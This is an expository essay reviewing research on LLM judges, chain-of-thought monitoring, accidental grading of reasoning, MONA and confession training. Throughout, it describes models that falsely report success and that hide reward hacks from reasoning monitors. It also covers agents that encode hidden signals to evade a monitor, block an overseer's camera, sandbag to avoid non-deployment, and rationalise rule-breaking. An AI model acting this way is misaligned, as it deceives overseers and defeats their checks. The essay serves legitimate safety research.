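Many agents now train on judges that read the record of an entire run. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, looked at every screenshot from a run and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The team hid the agent's responses from the judge, because agents sometimes described successes that hadn't happened.

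To test this choice, they trained separate agents with different judges on tasks in three desktop apps. They also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs:

| What the judge saw | Share of passed runs that were real successes | Recall of successes | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
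| All screenshots, with several verdicts combined | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

When the judge could see the agent's responses, it passed more real successes but also many more failures. The agent trained on its verdicts did 1.6 points worse, which is a small difference for a comparison of this kind. More importantly, the team never measured whether that agent's responses became more boastful. The result shows that reading an agent's text can make a judge less useful for training, but not that the agent learned to exploit the judge.

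Yang and colleagues also tested the trained agent on OSWorld, a collection of 369 computer tasks, 30 of which are impossible. When a task is impossible, the agent should declare that it can't be done. The published averages imply that the agent did so on about 90% of the impossible tasks before training and about 70% afterwards, although its success rate on the other tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become overconfident because the judge passed some failed runs, or that the judge didn't know the software well enough to recognize an impossible task.

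Neither explanation involves the agent's wording, because this judge never saw its responses. The case is more like the CUDA example, where the agent should have stopped but stopping made it look bad. The change may be partly an improvement, because an agent that used to give up too easily would also have scored well on impossible tasks.

Researchers could test whether training on such a judge teaches false reports by training two copies of the same agent, each with its own judge, and showing the agent's closing report to only one of the judges. At regular intervals, a program would check the end states, and the researchers would measure what share of its failed runs each copy reports as successes. If that share rose only in the copy whose judge reads the report, the likely cause would be the judge's reliance on the report. If it rose in both, something else in the training would be the cause.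 None of the experiments above made this comparison, and some of the training runs that come closest looked at the model's private reasoning instead of its closing report.

A judge could also keep learning while the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how WebRL trains its reward model on runs by the current agent, which should help the judge keep up with changes in the agent's behavior. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time as an open problem.

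## Training runs that changed what models write in their reasoning

Training can also change the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Some developers read this text to catch misbehavior, so they lose a safeguard if training makes it less candid.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The monitor is usually a second language model, which may also see the first model's actions and final answer.

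### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Suppose the agent that deleted the backups had first written that the files looked like the customer's backups, but nothing else was big enough to reach the target. Its reasoning would then show that it knew the files probably mattered and deleted them anyway, while the list of file names shows only that they probably mattered.

Reading an agent's reasoning can help a monitor catch misbehavior, even though *Gaming the Judge* found that the reasoning can make judges easier to fool. Those judges believed claims that favored the agent, while a monitor looks mainly for admissions of misbehavior. A model that hasn't learned to hide anything is unlikely to produce a false admission, so finding one is strong evidence. The significance of finding none depends on how often the model admits misbehavior when it occurs.

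Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs, admits it in 90% of those, and never makes a false admission. Only about 1% of the runs without an admission then involve cheating. If training lowers the admission rate to 30% and the model cheats as often as before, about 7% of the runs without an admission involve cheating. A monitor that flags admissions would raise a third as many alarms, which could easily look like an improvement.

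OpenAI calls this kind of monitoring an important part of its safety strategy and already uses it to detect reward hacking in its reasoning models and in the agents it uses internally. In a separate post, OpenAI says the reasoning of today's models is generally easy to monitor but warns that this may not last.

A 2025 paper by Baker and others found that models penalized for what they write in their reasoning can disguise that reasoning while continuing the bad behavior. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) cites this finding.

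### Why a penalty can work at first and then backfire

If a model is penalized for admitting that it cheats, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without admitting it. Which behavior training favors depends on how well the monitor recognizes cheating that the model doesn't admit.

For example, a model might earn 1 point when a program it writes passes a set of tests and lose 1 point when a monitor raises an alarm. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor catches 95% of the cheating that the model discusses in its reasoning but only 30% of the cheating that it doesn't mention. The average reward is then 0.20 for an honest attempt, 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for open cheating and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for silent cheating.

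Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the frequency of a behavior by e^reward, after which the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the effect of a penalty can reverse over time:

| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Open cheating | Silent cheating | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 47% |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 9% | 33% |
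| 10 | 24% | 5% | 71% | 26% |

After four rounds, total cheating has dropped from 50% to 41%, so the penalty seems to work. Silent cheating gets the most reward but starts out rare, so it takes time to spread. After ten rounds, the model cheats in 76% of its runs, but a developer who watched only the alarms would miss the increase because the alarms have kept falling.

The penalty does reduce cheating, since without it this model would cheat in nearly all of its runs by round 10. But almost all of that cheating would be open, and the monitor would flag about 94% of the runs, so the developers would know something was wrong with the tests and could repair them.

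With the penalty, silent cheating would earn less than an honest attempt if the monitor caught more than 80% of it. To catch that much, the monitor would have to recognize cheating from the program itself.

This is the main argument for keeping a model's reasoning from its grader during training. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues hid the agent's responses from the judge because the responses misled it. A developer who hides the reasoning also wants to preserve it as evidence, and can still use a monitor to find faulty tasks. Developers have not always managed to keep the reasoning from the grader.

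### Google's accidental experiment

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any model it released, and found three changes over the course of training:

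- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in the use of words like "hack", not in the number of hacks that the model discussed openly. A model can use such a word several times about one shortcut, or while deciding against one. The figure therefore can't be combined with the shares of silent hacks to conclude that the total number of hacks fell by almost half.

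The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks that occurred, so they don't show how many there were. The table starts from 100 hacks and applies these shares to three possible totals at the end of training:

| | Total hacks | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End, if the total fell by 69% | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| End, if the total stayed the same | 100 | 64 | 36 |
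| End, if the total rose by 26% | 126 | 80 | 46 |

The number of silent hacks therefore rose unless the total number of hacks fell by more than 69%. That is unlikely, since the features associated with hacking became more common. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the model committed about four times as many silent hacks at the end as at the start. But the features are only an indirect sign of hacking, and one solution may have several of them, so the last row is a rough estimate.

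A monitor that recognized a hack only when the reasoning mentioned it could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start of training. By the end, after the mistake, it could still have caught up to 63.6%.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, because training on a flawed reward can make hacking more common by itself.

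### The same mistake at Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed similar mistakes in the training of models that it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews three cases. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and CoT stands for chain of thought.)

In the largest case, a technical error gave the reward function access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a description quoted in a reader's comment below the post, it was limited to three kinds of tasks: operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

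An earlier error affected only Opus 4.6, in less than 0.01% of training samples, mostly near the end of training. The third case, Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training, rather than because of a bug.

A reward function that receives the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily use it. A program that runs tests on the model's code would give the same reward whatever the reasoning contained. An LLM judge's score is more likely to depend on the reasoning, as *Gaming the Judge* showed. The 8% is therefore only an upper limit on how often the reasoning affected the reward.

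Redwood describes a test in which developers would change only the reasoning in a sample of runs and see whether the reward changes. The test would use the design of *Gaming the Judge* as a routine check on a training system.

An even simpler check is to read what the reward function receives. Redwood estimates that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the samples contained the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, at a rate of 0.01%, it would be about 1%. Finding errors that rare requires an automatic search or a closer look at the parts of training that matter most.

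Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. These are guesses by outsiders who haven't seen the system. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority for the company. Redwood is more concerned about what happens if developers make similar mistakes with more dangerous models.

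None of this shows that the Anthropic models became less candid. Because the error affected only three areas, researchers could test for this by comparing how openly the models reason in those areas with how openly they reason elsewhere. The three areas also differ from the rest in other ways, so researchers should make the same comparison for an earlier model that didn't have the error.

### OpenAI's case and the limits of its evidence

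In its post on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading models' reasoning during training. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs for graded reasoning, and found that LLM graders for several recent models had been able to read the reasoning of the model they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could read the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

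OpenAI investigated and concluded that accidentally grading chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) probably had no substantial effect. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

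OpenAI's first piece of evidence is a comparison between graders that could read the reasoning and graders that couldn't. Access had no easily measurable effect on the rewards. But the comparison could have missed small effects, because graders that never see the reasoning also disagree with each other when their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree in, say, 3% of cases, nobody would notice that access to the reasoning had changed another 1% of the verdicts.

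Even a small effect could matter in such a large training run. The reviewer supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking trained on 10 trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected trajectories and access changed 1% of the grades there, the mistake would have influenced the training on

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

The total is a guess, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. But the reviewer thinks even this small fraction could exceed the training done in most published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable.

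The second piece of evidence is that a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI took the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

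A constant score rules out a large general decline but might not reveal a change in something the model rarely mentions. In the reviewer's example, the model writes in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it wants power nobody has given it, and the grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories. They would make up 0.0015% of all trajectories, though the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. The model could learn to stop mentioning this goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer considers it plausible but unlikely that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying, and puts the probability at perhaps 3%.

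In that scenario, the model would probably still reveal in its reasoning that it was about to do something harmful, so a monitor could stop it. But the model's developers would have lost an early sign that it had bad goals.

OpenAI also ran experiments to measure how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. Training with various amounts did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than the training of any released model. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for those properties but suspects that others change at different speeds. For example, a model might stop mentioning bad goals before its general style changes.

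The results of Google's run and OpenAI's experiments are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so mentioning one could directly lower the model's reward. The reasoning apparently had little effect on the scores from OpenAI's graders, even when they could see it. The important factor is how strongly the reasoning affects the reward, and the share of runs in which a grader could see the reasoning is a poor measure of that.

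Much of this assessment depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer could not check several statements and would not have found the published evidence convincing if OpenAI had been trying to mislead. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

### Models that talk themselves into breaking the rules

Reasoning can become less useful even when it isn't graded. Howe and Carroll trained models without grading the content of their reasoning and then gave them instructions that conflicted with the training. The models increasingly wrote arguments that actions that broke the instructions were consistent with those instructions.

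The team trained five versions of Llama 3 8B. One learned to comply with harmful requests, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Two others learned to advise people choosing between a safe option and a gamble, with one recommending the safe option and the other the gamble. The last two learned to advise people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and again each recommended a different option.

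The model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each consisting of reasoning and an answer. In the HarmBench version, another copy of Llama 3 8B scored how fully each response complied with the request. In the other versions, a response earned 1 point if it recommended the desired option and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then used the highest-scoring response as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example. The team repeated this for ten rounds. They penalized responses in the wrong format but did not directly reward or penalize what the model wrote in its reasoning.

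After training, the team tested each version on about 60 new prompts. They added a list of principles, which they call a constitution, opposite to what the model had learned. The version trained to comply with harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the possible harm, and the one trained to prefer quick rewards had to favor long-term benefit.

All five versions followed the constitution less as training went on. They tended to reinterpret it or play down its importance rather than ignore it. In one case, the model justified a racist essay as good for society, reasoning that the anger it caused would raise awareness and help combat racism. In another, the model recommended an immediate reward over a larger one, although the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It dismissed the larger reward with the remark "I may not even need it in a year".

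Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion that the reasoner already wants to reach. Motivated reasoning can accurately record a biased process, unlike unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Monitors that look for admissions have trouble detecting it because the model never writes that it is doing anything wrong.

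The instructions may have encouraged some of these justifications. For the four advice versions, the team asked the model to state what it believed was the right answer before going through the principles, and a model that has just committed to an answer is likely to defend it. The models complied more often when the team simply told them to follow the constitution. But in most settings compliance still fell during training, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly.

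To measure the change, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 examples by hand. These ratings matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, so Gemini's ratings seem fairly reliable. When the team tried the smaller Llama 3 8B as the rater, they disagreed with many of its ratings.

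### How often the reasoning fooled a smaller monitor

The team then used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether a response followed the spirit of the constitution, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but approved the same response after reading the reasoning. These cases became more common during training in all five versions.

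This count shows that reasoning can make a small monitor abandon a correct verdict. The count may have increased only because the models broke the constitution more often as training went on, not because their arguments became more persuasive. If the reasoning always misled the monitor in 20% of violations, the count would rise from 2 to 10 as the number of violations rose from 10 to 50. The share of violations in which the monitor was misled would be a better measure.

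The count also includes only cases in which the reasoning did harm. In other cases, the reasoning may have helped the monitor notice a violation it had missed in the answer. Without those cases, the result doesn't show whether a small monitor would do better overall if developers hid the reasoning from it.

The reasoning fooled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, much less often. It did so in at most 2 of about 60 cases, and this number didn't rise with training. Similarly, in Xu's tests with video clips, a false log misled the open models far more than the commercial ones.

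Howe and Carroll object that developers usually rely on small, cheap monitors because running a large one on everything would cost too much. The small monitor could pass suspicious cases to a larger one, but it won't pass on a case that the argument has led it to approve. Also sending the larger monitor a random sample of approved cases would at least show how often this happens.

The conflict in the experiment was deliberately extreme. All the training rewarded behavior that the constitution later prohibited, and no serious developer would train a model entirely on such data. Howe and Carroll themselves ask what would happen if only 5% of the data were bad. They used one small model from 2024 and ran each experiment once.

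Still, milder versions of this conflict are plausible. An agent trained by a judge that rewards confident reports might later be told to report every failure. It could then argue in its reasoning that the task was complete in every way that mattered to the user. Nobody has shown that agents learn to do this, but a monitor looking for intent to deceive would probably find none in such an argument.

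### Is ungraded reasoning still worth reading?

Most current measurements suggest that models' written reasoning can be monitored. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They first checked that the ratings changed when they deliberately damaged the text. Several leading models scored high on both properties on difficult problems.

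Reasoning can score high without being honest, however. The argument about not needing the reward in a year is easy to follow and leads straight to the model's answer, so it could score well on both measures. Emmons and colleagues recommend their method for tracking how changes in training affect ordinary reasoning, but say it can't replace tests of models that deliberately evade a monitor.

Howe and Carroll cite research suggesting that a model's reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is hard enough that the model needs the reasoning to solve it, because leaving out important steps would make the model fail. This helps a monitor when a harmful plan is complicated, but it probably helps much less with false reports of success, since a model can claim to have finished a task without written reasoning.

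Training that grades only a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, partly because the same network writes both and habits it learns in one may carry over to the other. Redwood's review of OpenAI's case calls this spillover and notes that researchers have observed it. The reviewer thinks spillover could easily matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of a small amount of reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, makes a similar guess about Anthropic. He believes that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but he doesn't think the accidental exposure is the main cause. In his view, Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from the answer very strictly and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so grading the answer also grades some of the thinking. His guess is informed but not based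 on measurements.

If training on an agent's output also strongly affects its reasoning, a rule against grading the reasoning gives it less protection than the rule seems to. A judge that punishes an agent for admitting failures in its closing report might also make the agent less likely to mention them in its reasoning. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent, one with a judge that punishes these admissions and one with a judge that doesn't, and comparing the copies' reasoning. Both judges would see only the closing report.

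New models may also inherit the problem from older ones. OpenAI sometimes trains its models on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new one could learn to do the same even if nobody graded the new model's reasoning. A developer would then have to examine the history of the training data as well as the current reward function.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still does better than all current models on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could hide things more easily if training gave it a reason to, but the ability doesn't show that it hides anything.

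A change in how models reason could weaken monitoring even if no grader ever sees the reasoning text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking typical of reasoning models. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

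## Two training methods that judge descriptions on purpose

Rewarding results instead of descriptions doesn't make training safe. The *NetHack* agent in the oracle task earned its reward for a result and learned to fake it. An agent that acts for a long time before anyone grades it has many chances to fake results, because its early actions can shape the evidence that a later check relies on.

Two training methods deliberately reward something other than consequences. MONA, from Google DeepMind, rewards an agent for actions that look like part of a good plan. Confessions, from OpenAI, reward a model for reporting accurately on its own answer.

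### Approving an action before seeing its effects

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning assigns credit. An action at step t gets credit for its own reward and for every later one:

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

MONA cuts off this sum after the first term and adds an approval score A:

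r(t) + A(t)

The score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, a person or a model, must not base the score on what the action led to. The training is myopic (short-sighted) because later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together produce a high reward that none would produce alone. In one of the team's experiments, an agent writes tests for a programming problem, then earns a reward for writing a program that passes them. An LLM judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover, and this score counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial.

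With invented scores, the credit for the first step looks like this:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests because they make the second step, writing the program, easier. In MONA, the program's score reinforces only the second step, so the agent gains nothing by using the first to make it easier. This works even if the overseer has never thought of the trick and couldn't recognize it.

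Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their framework, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if its action can affect the reward through that variable. In ordinary training, every later state and reward meets this condition, but in MONA only the current state, reward and approval do.

The table also shows that MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit, so it only stops training from discouraging varied tests and doesn't teach the agent to write them. An agent that already writes trivial tests might keep doing so. An agent might also unintentionally carry out the first half of a hack because that half looks good by itself.

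### Three tests of MONA

The programming experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 1,149 problems. The model was already good at them, so the team instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent's measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its programs did better on separate tests that the team had held back.

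In the second experiment, the misleading part is a description. An agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewrite. A monitor reads the rewrite and penalizes any hint of nationality. The team built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. The agent scores 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

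The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. The data favored Welsh applicants, and the agent described one Welsh applicant's loan as small relative to income. When the team changed only the nationality to English, the agent stressed how little money the applicant had left to spend. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

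Both agents received the same scores at each step, so a judge that checks every step isn't enough to prevent this kind of hack. If training still credits earlier steps for later rewards, the agent learns to take steps that score well with the judge and also set up the later reward.

The monitor's penalty apparently didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so it learned the indirect method first.

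The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from Google DeepMind's published data:

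| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The team also started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed the habit. This shows that MONA can remove a hack an agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from discovering one. But the approval scores in this game came from a program that already played it as intended, so the overseer had a standard for what a good plan looked like.

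### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating it in advance would probably have given it a low score.

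An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent, because recognizing a good move is easier than finding one. The team proves that if the approval scores correctly predict how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and it may do better because it can pick the best action at every step. Ordinary training can improve the agent further, but if the reward is imperfect, the gains may come from hacking it.

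A designer can also compromise by giving each action credit for the next few rewards but not all of them. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening this horizon helped agents with unreliable approval scores complete the task, but making it too long brought back the hacking. The safe length depended on how many steps the hack needed, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought monitoring and repairing faulty rewards would be enough for the time being, and proposed MONA for future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate.

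Heath tried to replace the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best version produced no hacking, but its agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to push one box into a hole may also be unable to block a camera and push in two. The learned overseer had also trained on examples labeled as intended behavior or hacking, although MONA's main attraction is that nobody needs to recognize the hack.

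### Can a plausible explanation win approval?

In Farquhar and colleagues' proof, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval score, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. They say designers can let the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make hacking within a single step more likely.

They answer that MONA makes the overseer's problem easier, because judging one action doesn't require working out how dozens of actions fit together. Designers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and use other methods to help the overseer evaluate it. The team calls this a pragmatic argument, since nothing guarantees that a single misleading step will be easy to spot.

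In the backup case, deleting the folder is a single step. Even with MONA, an overseer who reads only that the agent wants to clean up temporary files would probably approve the deletion, while one who also sees the file names should not.

MONA would help with a more elaborate version of the case, in which the agent doesn't list the folder first, so that nobody can later tell what was in it. If the run then got a good grade, ordinary training would reinforce the decision not to look. In MONA, a good grade for the closing message wouldn't affect that earlier decision. But the closing message is itself a single step, so an agent could still earn approval with a false one. *Gaming the Judge* showed that some judges easily accept such claims.

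An overseer can also go wrong by trying too hard to predict the result. One variant of the loan experiment computed the approval score by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking whether that decision matched the data. The agent learned to sway this copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the plan seems good rather than whether it will score well.

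### Paying for an honest report

Confessions apply to the report instead of the action. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarizes the method, which Joglekar and others describe in a longer paper. After a model has answered a user, a message asks it for a second text with three parts:

- A list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied.
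- An analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them.
- A list of uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

During training, the model receives one reward for its answer and another for its confession. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect the reward for turning themselves in.

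Rewarding the answer and the confession separately can make admitting a violation score higher than denying it. Suppose a model has cheated and earned 1 point for its answer. The judge of the confession gives another point if it accepts the confession as true. It accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. If admitting the violation cancelled the point for the answer, the model would earn 0.9 points on average by admitting it and 1.5 by denying it. With separate rewards, it earns 1.9 on average by admitting it and 1.5 by denying it. The judge is equally easy to fool in both cases, but with separate rewards the model keeps the point for its answer whether or not it admits cheating.

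### Where the argument needs a good grader

Separating the rewards removes the penalty for admitting a violation, but honesty earns more reward than lying only if the judge is more likely to accept a true account than a false one. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases because lying well is hard. A model that cheated on a test can show exactly how, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The judge can therefore make some mistakes, and it doesn't need advance information about whether the model broke a rule.

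This reasoning is weaker for subtle violations. Suppose a judge would notice hidden data manipulation only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. A confession that lists a few harmless faults and omits the manipulation would then succeed 99% of the time, and an honest one 95%, so training would favor the omission. A model might learn to report whatever the judge would believe, and to be truthful only where the judge could detect a falsehood.

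In the method's defense, a model usually can't predict exactly what a judge will miss. If it has hard evidence of its own violation, admitting it may be the safer choice. Designers could also give the judge more time to investigate than the model had, or give a larger reward for admitting the most serious violations. But these measures all improve the judge, so the method still needs a good one.

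### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating or inventing facts. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% seems to be a share of all runs, since OpenAI sorts them into four groups by whether the model complied and whether it confessed. The model would then have concealed a larger share of its violations: 8.8% if it broke its instructions in half of the runs, or 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

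In a separate experiment, the team asked the model being trained for texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, which often fooled the judge. The judge became worse at detecting wrong answers as training went on, yet the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

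A model could reach that rate by confessing every time, but Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the answer met the requirements. This result is the best evidence for the method, because training with the same weak judge made the answers worse but the confessions better. However, it comes from a violation that anyone can verify by counting. OpenAI also didn't train a copy of the model on this task without rewarding confessions, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from that reward.

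OpenAI examined cases where models failed to confess and found that almost all came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A customer-service agent that wrongly believes it has issued a refund would therefore repeat the error in its confession. Confessions should help more with the false claims in OverclaimBench, where the agent's own record shows which files it never opened.

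Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed the confessions little when the model hadn't misbehaved.

Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. But a developer would most want to know the motive, which is also much harder for a grader to check than a wrong answer.

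Better confessions also don't necessarily mean the model became more honest. It confessed fairly well before this training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in those earlier confessions either. Training may mainly have taught it to check its work more thoroughly. Showing an effect on honesty would require tests in which the untrained model lies in its confessions.

A confession can't fully replace the chain of thought. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, partly because the tests asked what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had broken a rule. A model may also answer every question in a confession honestly but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they might still be useful if monitors had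 less reasoning to read.

### Other ways to get an honest report

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* suggests that a separate form isn't enough.

This 2026 paper studies a self-report that the model is prompted to write together with its answer, with no separate reward for honesty. The self-report mirrored the answer's prose. Confessions differ from this self-report in timing and training, so the result doesn't show which difference matters. But it is a reason not to treat a form the agent fills in as independent evidence.

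In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) teach models honesty through examples instead of rewards. They train each model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, lying half of the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. Questioning the trained models revealed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, while the untrained baseline lied and scored 0. The training doesn't need a judge to recognize honesty, because the researchers already know which answers are lies. However, someone has to supply answers that are known to be lies, and the models have to generalize from simple facts to their own objectives.

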